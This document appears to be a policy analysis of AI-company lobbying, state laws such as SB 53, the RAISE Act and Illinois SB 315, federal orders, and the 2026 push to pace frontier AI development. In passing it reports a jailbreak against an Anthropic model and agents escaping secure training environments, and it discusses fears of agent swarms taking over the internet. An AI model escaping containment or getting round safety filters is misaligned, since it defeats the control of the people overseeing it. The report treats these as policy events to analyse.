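Lobbying continues after an election, whoever wins. In 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress, according to WYSU's report on an analysis by the reform group Issue One. That is more than Leading the Future spent on federal candidates in the whole election cycle.

The newer AI companies account for little of it. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly double its spending a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $1.56 million, more than four times as much as a year earlier. At those rates, OpenAI would spend about $4 million a year and Anthropic about $6 million. The four companies in Issue One's total averaged nearly $13 million each, so Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia must together have spent far more than OpenAI.

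The larger companies also lobby on other issues, including privacy, children's safety and competition law for Meta and Google, and chip export controls for Nvidia. Their lobbying totals therefore overstate how much they spend to influence AI safety rules, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying probably concerns AI.

Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, even though Anthropic is the one asking for stricter rules. Its first donation to Public First Action was about 13 times what it spent on lobbying that quarter. Spending totals cannot show whether a company asks for stronger or weaker rules, or whether officials listen.

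## Laws and government decisions: what the companies wanted and what they got

Comparing the drafts of a law can sometimes show whether officials listened to a company. If a company asks for a change and the final text contains it, lobbying may be the reason, although the officials may have wanted the change anyway. This section covers the states first because they have passed laws on frontier AI and Congress has not.

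### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After getting several of the amendments, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them in risky ways.

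MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* attributes Newsom's veto to tech industry lobbying. That is plausible, but several Democrats in Congress and some AI researchers had also urged him to reject the bill. Spending by AI super PACs cannot explain the veto, because Leading the Future launched the following year.

State legislators turned from liability to transparency partly because of that fight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Newsom signed the result, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier safety policy and follow it. They must also publish a safety report by the time they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law does not ban dangerous releases or require audits, although an earlier draft would have required audits from 2030.

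Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to count companies as compliant if they followed similar European or federal rules, and the final law allows something like this for incident reports. According to City & State (2025), a New York political magazine, legislators significantly changed the bill at the request of powerful AI developers.

Anthropic already published most of what SB 53 requires, so the law meant little extra work for it and made its rivals publish the same kind of information. But the theory of regulatory capture predicts rules that burden newcomers, and SB 53 exempts companies below the revenue threshold from its heaviest duties.

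### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required outside audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened to veto the bill if its sponsors refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). They compromised, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

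The final law left out the audits and the ban on dangerous releases, but the sponsors won stricter incident reporting, with a deadline of 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the law takes effect in January 2027.

The strongest evidence that industry lobbying changed the wording of an AI law comes from New York. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists argued companies needed uniform state rules and negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53. Most of the final text matches what they wanted.

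Hochul justified the changes by writing that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She negotiates amendments to about one in seven of the bills she receives, so some changes were likely even without lobbying, though replacing almost the whole text was more unusual.

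The sponsors did not give up despite the threat of election spending. One of them, Alex Bores, kept negotiating even though Leading the Future was already campaigning against him. After Hochul signed the law, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it, although OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Otherwise, the law closely follows the other two states' definitions and duties.

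TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the bill would require auditors to make subjective judgements without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, supported the bill, and it passed with broad bipartisan support, according to Capitol News Illinois. The public record does not show whether it would have passed without the two companies' support.

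The auditors check whether a company complies with its own safety policy, so a company with a weak policy could pass easily. The developer also hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before Duflo and colleagues' experiment.

The law takes effect in January 2027, and its audits start a year later. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fines alone would not persuade such a company to delay a profitable model, though it might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit.

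### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Senate rules limit what a budget bill can contain. To get around them, a Senate committee made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

Google, Meta and other large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, and OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium, as did many state officials from both parties and groups campaigning for children's safety online. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

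The moratorium was less unpopular than the vote made it look. A compromise had just collapsed, so senators who had supported the moratorium had little to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail. Still, the companies failed to get a change they badly wanted. Leading the Future launched the following month with preemption as a main goal, so its campaign spending looks more like a response to this defeat than a cause of Congress's decision.

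In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress to block state AI laws had failed, President Trump signed an executive order against them. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois went further the following summer.

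Trump's order gave the industry's supporters much of the policy they had asked for, but little immediate relief. It may have strengthened the case for uniform rules during the last week of negotiations in New York. But Hochul had proposed copying California before Trump signed the order, so it does not explain her main demand.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A company that refuses a government demand can therefore lose business to a rival that is willing to negotiate.

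The designation was costly enough that Anthropic fought it in court, and an appeals panel upheld it in September. But it had not forced the company to give up its two restrictions, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly.

In June, the administration issued a memorandum on military AI. It bans "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of US citizens, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's, because surveillance can be both widespread and lawful. The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy.

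### The order of June 2026

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the administration became more worried about AI's hacking abilities. Trump was due on 21 May to sign an order on testing frontier models, but he postponed the signing, saying he disliked parts of the order. He had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

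Trump signed the revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

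The draft had included a 90-day review. The Next Web described that review as mandatory and called the change a victory for the pro-industry faction. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the opposite assessment, that officials worried about safety had mostly won because the draft and the signed order were almost the same apart from the length of the review.

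Even so, the shorter review could be valuable. If a new model raised Anthropic's sales by 10%, releasing it 60 days earlier would bring in about $1.1 billion more at its third-quarter rate of sales. The gain would be smaller if the company used the review period for tests it needed anyway. The reported calls suggest that personal access to the president affected the order. No public evidence connects the change to a particular donation, and people as prominent as Sacks can reach the president without donating.

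### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power: export-control law, which normally restricts what companies may send abroad. It directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

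The government was concerned about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. It warned that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. But it repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear and fair legal process.

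On 26 June, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to the Miami Herald, federal testers had approved the filter, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

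Anthropic also promised to let federal officials test future frontier models before release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that continued hostility could have disrupted the company's plan to sell shares. Competition for investors may therefore have made Anthropic more willing to cooperate with the government.

Some observers doubted that the government's motive was safety. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. The dispute with the Pentagon makes that plausible, but it does not explain why the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI did so two weeks later, on 26 June. Sam Altman said the company had planned to open access that day. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July.

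OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its models were on sale. The difference could reflect hostility towards Anthropic. Bove, citing Politico, also mentions that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which could also explain it.

### Why critics call it licensing

In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. A licence is permission that someone must get before acting. Conner set out the argument in more detail for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank where he works:

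1. The June order set up a government review before release, which companies could join voluntarily.
2. The export controls on Anthropic showed what could happen to a company whose model the government considered unsafe.
3. OpenAI then limited its launch on request and waited for approval.
4. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

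Conner argues that none of these steps creates a licensing system by itself, but that together they give the government control over when a company may release a model and who gets it first. A developer can legally refuse to take part, but it knows that the government may then take its product off the market.

The argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by contrast, had read the June order as proof that the administration had little interest in regulating. That was a reasonable reading of the text, but the administration restricted two companies' models within the month.

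Calling this licensing is open to legal objections. Just Security argued that the president could not create a licensing system without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, export-control law is a strained basis for the directive. But Anthropic complied the same day, despite its objections. A company may obey an order it could eventually defeat in court if every week off the market is expensive.

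The system also lacks features that make ordinary licensing predictable, such as published standards and a clear way to appeal. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments. The second question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute has tested several American models before release, including Fable 5.

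AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors. But the leading companies did not ask for this version of licensing. OpenAI said it should not become the long-term default, and Anthropic wanted written rules.

### The bills before Congress

By 17 September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One obstacle had been preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far, but judged it harmful overall because it would preempt so many state laws.

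The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft but was narrower. Its July version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set binding federal standards and let states go beyond them.

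By December, the three main bills all left stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, revised by Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, requires approval before a company releases an advanced model. It would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.
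- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, puts government evaluators inside companies. Models would have to meet federal standards, and officials could limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Leading the Future's donors wanted one light national standard, so it is a setback for them that the bills no longer include preemption. Public First's donors got more of what they wanted, but the summer's safety incidents and the Democrats' victory in November are at least as likely as Public First's spending to explain the change.

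None of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would not apply until 18 months after it passed. At the recent rate of one leading model every four days, developers would release more than 130 in that time.

The federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point White House agreement on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement remains voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

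### Where money plausibly mattered

| Decision | What companies wanted | What happened | Likely effect of industry money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | OpenAI, Google and Meta: no law; Anthropic: a narrower one | Newsom vetoed an amended bill | Lobbying plausibly contributed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic: passage; OpenAI: credit for following other rules | Newsom signed it without audits | Plausibly narrowed the wording |
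| RAISE Act (2025) | Industry lobbyists: a text like SB 53 | Hochul got most of that text | Probably changed the wording |
| SB 315 (2026) | TechNet: no audits; OpenAI and Anthropic: passage | Pritzker signed it with audits | Opposition failed |
| State-law moratorium (2025) | Google and Meta: passage; Anthropic: defeat | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Failed |
| December 2025 order | Industry groups: relief from state laws | New York and Illinois passed laws anyway | Little immediate benefit |
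| June 2026 order | Technology leaders: a weaker review | Trump delayed it 12 days and shortened the review | Access mattered; the role of money is unclear |
| Export controls and GPT-5.6 limits (2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI: broad access | The government restricted both | Failed |

The industry did best when one official could change or reject a text, as Newsom, Hochul and Trump could. It did worse in the Senate and the Illinois legislature, where it had to persuade many legislators who voted publicly. This fits the idea that money has more influence over details that few voters follow. But there are only a few cases, and governors and presidents often make the last changes to a text whether or not anyone lobbies them.

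The industry was also divided in several of these fights. Anthropic opposed the moratorium that other companies wanted, and OpenAI disagreed with the trade groups in Illinois. A total for "industry spending" therefore includes money spent on opposing sides.

Lobbying explains the successes in the table better than campaign spending does. The super PACs did not exist when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and their attacks on Bores did not make him abandon his bill. Supporting Trump did not protect companies from policy changes either. The technology industry had bet heavily on his hands-off approach and was struggling to respond to the changes by late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

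### Whether the rules changed a model

So far, the state laws have mainly changed what companies must publish. A large developer that published a new frontier model's safety report six weeks late, as xAI did with Grok 4, would violate SB 53. The requirement gives outsiders earlier information, but no public record shows that a state law has delayed a launch or changed how a company trained a model. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by December 2026.

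Federal action had larger effects, taking Fable 5 off the market for 19 days and leading Anthropic to add a filter. If the two withdrawn models would have raised sales by 10%, Anthropic lost about $250 million in sales, far more than any fine under the Illinois law. The safety benefit was less certain, because Anthropic maintained that the reported technique gave users no dangerous ability they could not get elsewhere.

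The government's request delayed the general launch of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks. The evidence of government influence is unusually clear in this case because Altman said publicly what OpenAI would have done without the request. Neither intervention is known to have changed how the companies trained their models. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would affect training directly.

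## The 2026 call to slow down: a case in which all three pressures met

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities. Within nine hours, the leaders of three rival developers publicly agreed with him. Their companies were racing each other, most had safety policies, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away. Their next actions are therefore a rough test of which pressure matters most.

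### The proposal and its endorsements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he treated as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

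Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

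His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

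He also said the slowdown in the second step could last no longer than the US lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when each rival responded. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

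In an interview the day before the essay came out, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision spared OpenAI the scrutiny of public shareholders, but the company still needed investors. By the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic, which had called for the slowdown, went ahead with its plans to go public.

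### What each view predicts

| View | What should follow the endorsements | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition dominates | Statements, but no slowdown | A company slows down while its rivals are free to continue |
| Company policy matters | Costly steps that a company takes alone | Companies take only cheap steps, or wait for rivals to match them |
| Politics dominates | Restraint that rises and falls with the threat of legislation | Companies take costly steps when no law is likely, or none when one is |

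### September to November

Releases continued, including the same-day launches by Anthropic and OpenAI ten days after the endorsements. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted Amodei's appeal with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. But METR's comparison mostly covers the year before the essay, so it does not show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

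Altman said the July break-in had forced OpenAI to pause some of its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training again because agents had escaped from another secure environment.

OpenAI's own figures from the summer suggest that such a pause may do little to slow a company overall. They appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026). After the July break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for about two weeks. In August, after early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, it moved the model to a more secure environment. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%.

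But the number of chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the cut. These figures imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the chips before the cut, and that total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI slowed work on the model it considered most dangerous but barely reduced its research overall.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he brought the companies together to sign the voluntary White House agreement on audits and internal controls. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reported, while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The next day, Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026), relying on one unnamed official, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun investigating safety practices at Anthropic and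 OpenAI.

### The steps of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still opposed stopping development, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable.

The speed limit, the most specific new idea, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people taking part in or understanding the process. A company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet InfoQ, reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days at first and that a regulator could extend it.

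Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Amodei argues that even two weeks prevents the fastest version of the loop, in which a model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the model first. In addition to its pause on general releases, Anthropic postponed the training of its newest model by at least six weeks.

The 14-day wait is much weaker than the proposed law. Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for 46 of those 60 days. With a 90-day wait, they can never use the newest model to improve the next one, because its successor is finished before the wait ends.

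OpenAI responded within hours with two safety principles for the whole industry, in a statement signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

### How to measure acceleration

Any agreement to slow down needs a shared measure of speed. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as the measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

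Anthropic had published its own measures of the speed of AI development in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). One was the share of the company's research and development that AI leads, which Anthropic put at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

Perplexity could show slow progress even as AI took over more of the research, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long research tasks with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. But outsiders can check perplexity more easily if everyone uses the same text, whereas Anthropic based its 26% figure on ratings from its own models.

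The two companies now share data on how fast their models are improving, but they disagree about how to measure it and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). Even if both were sincere, one could believe it was time to slow down while the other did not.

### Comparing the predictions with the record

Until late November, events largely fit the view that competition dominates. The companies made statements and kept releasing models, and OpenAI's interruptions followed security failures rather than the call to slow down. Anthropic's decisions on 30 November count against the strongest version of this view, because the company postponed training without a promise from Google or OpenAI to do the same.

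It is still uncertain how much that decision will hurt Anthropic. A six-week delay would end in mid-January at the earliest, and Anthropic could make up some of the time later. InfoQ quoted a user who had enjoyed Google's latest model and hoped Google would crush Anthropic. Angry online comments are poor evidence of what business customers will do, but Anthropic does risk losing customers to a rival.

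The case only partly supports the view that company policy matters. Anthropic took several steps alone, but the first was easy because METR had already started work inside the company in August. Anthropic gave up more with the November steps, but the safety policy's competitor clauses did not clearly require them. Those steps are better evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes hold back than that the written policy makes them do so.

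Anthropic's approach also has a drawback that this test does not measure. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

The timing fits the view that politics dominates. When Berkowitz wrote about the endorsements, 51 days before the elections, legislators were urging the House speaker to keep Congress in session to address AI. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation had added to the attention. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Anthropic took its most costly steps 27 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they will control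 from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

But METR's findings on acceleration and Anthropic's declaration that it had met its research threshold also came in November, so the threat of legislation was not the only thing that had grown. In June, before the autumn campaign, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei had called for mandatory testing. If the September appeal had been only an election tactic, Anthropic would have had little reason to do more after the election.

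### The dare to slow down alone

On the night of the endorsements, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that "this was just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

This is a fair test of sincerity, because a company can slow itself down without anyone's permission. Altman accepted part of the point, saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Anthropic's November steps partly answered the challenge, though they came eleven weeks later.

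The companies' main reply is that one of them slowing down would not achieve much, which is also what Anthropic said when it rewrote its safety policy. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, had described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The companies' reply supports a joint slowdown, but it does not excuse a company from taking smaller steps alone.

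### What antitrust law allows

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" because the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh such an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to limit output is a classic example, and that a joint pause in developing products closely resembles such an agreement.

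A safety justification might not help even if a court were willing to weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

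The legal risk depends on the kind of cooperation, and some kinds already take place. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, according to Lawfare. The International Center for Law & Economics noted that companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to detect rivals copying their models.

| Form of cooperation | Legal position |
|---|---|
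| One company slows down alone | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Companies test each other's public models | Two companies have done it; access to unreleased models is less certain |
| Companies share information about threats | Already happens, but they are unsure how much they may share |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
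| Companies agree with each other to pause | Risky; a court might find it illegal *per se* |
| Congress requires companies to pause | Lawful, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A joint pause would need commitments, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating to work. These features also make it legally dangerous, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement existed. Fudenberg and Koh also suggested embedded evaluators, which could let each company see whether its rivals are holding back, even if they have no direct agreement to pause.

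Uncertainty may also discourage legal cooperation. Just Security notes that federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that getting an official opinion can take months. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The agencies were considering new guidelines by June, and a clear statement on safety work would show companies what joint work is allowed.

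The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Four subscribers claimed that the endorsements were part of an illegal deal to slow development, and that slower development would make their subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to companies slowing down individually, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The launches later that month make it harder to argue that a deal existed, and public agreement with an essay is not a promise to act on it.

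Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a binding joint pause, but it does not explain why each company kept launching models in September, because any of them could have waited on its own.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The companies' request for an exemption made critics more suspicious. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for regulation while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

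The criticism is strongest against the exemption itself. If the leading companies could agree to improve their products more slowly, they could spend less on chips with less fear of losing customers to each other. The companies also seem to have asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

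The charge fits Amodei's proposed legislation less well. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. The speed limit would also apply to companies with the most advanced models, not to small newcomers, though the tests and audits could still burden newcomers unless the law exempted them.

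Few outside Anthropic have welcomed the plan so far, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described its reception as chilly. The companies could weaken the charge of regulatory capture by letting a regulator set and enforce the pace of development, without being allowed to negotiate it among themselves.

### The argument from China

Sacks and others object that a slowdown would let China catch up, and Berkowitz found no comparable call for restraint in China. Amodei accepts that a slowdown would let China catch up, so the one he proposes would last no longer than the US lead. Raschka's comparison with open-weight models puts that lead at about three months.

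Slowing down more gently does not get around this limit. Suppose the US lead is three months and Chinese developers progress as fast as US companies did before the slowdown. If US companies stop completely, Chinese developers catch up in three months. If US companies continue at half speed, Chinese developers take six months to catch up, but US companies make only three months' progress in that time. Either way, US progress is delayed by three months, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

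The lead may be longer if unreleased US models are counted. Chinese developers who copy US models would also slow down if US developers did. Amodei wants to extend the lead with tighter controls on chips and supports three bills in Congress for that purpose, according to Mowshowitz. He also wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety, and welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

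Competition with China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long slowdown than against a short one. If every US developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

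## What the pressures mean for researchers inside the companies

Many employees had asked for a way to slow AI down before the heads of their companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Researchers work with a model long before customers see it, and some run the tests that the safety policies require. They also own shares in the companies whose models they test, and their contracts limit what they may say about those companies.

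### What staff have said

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. The statement warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so it asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for pacing AI development.

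*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, and Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

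Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under, not fake. Coxon said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

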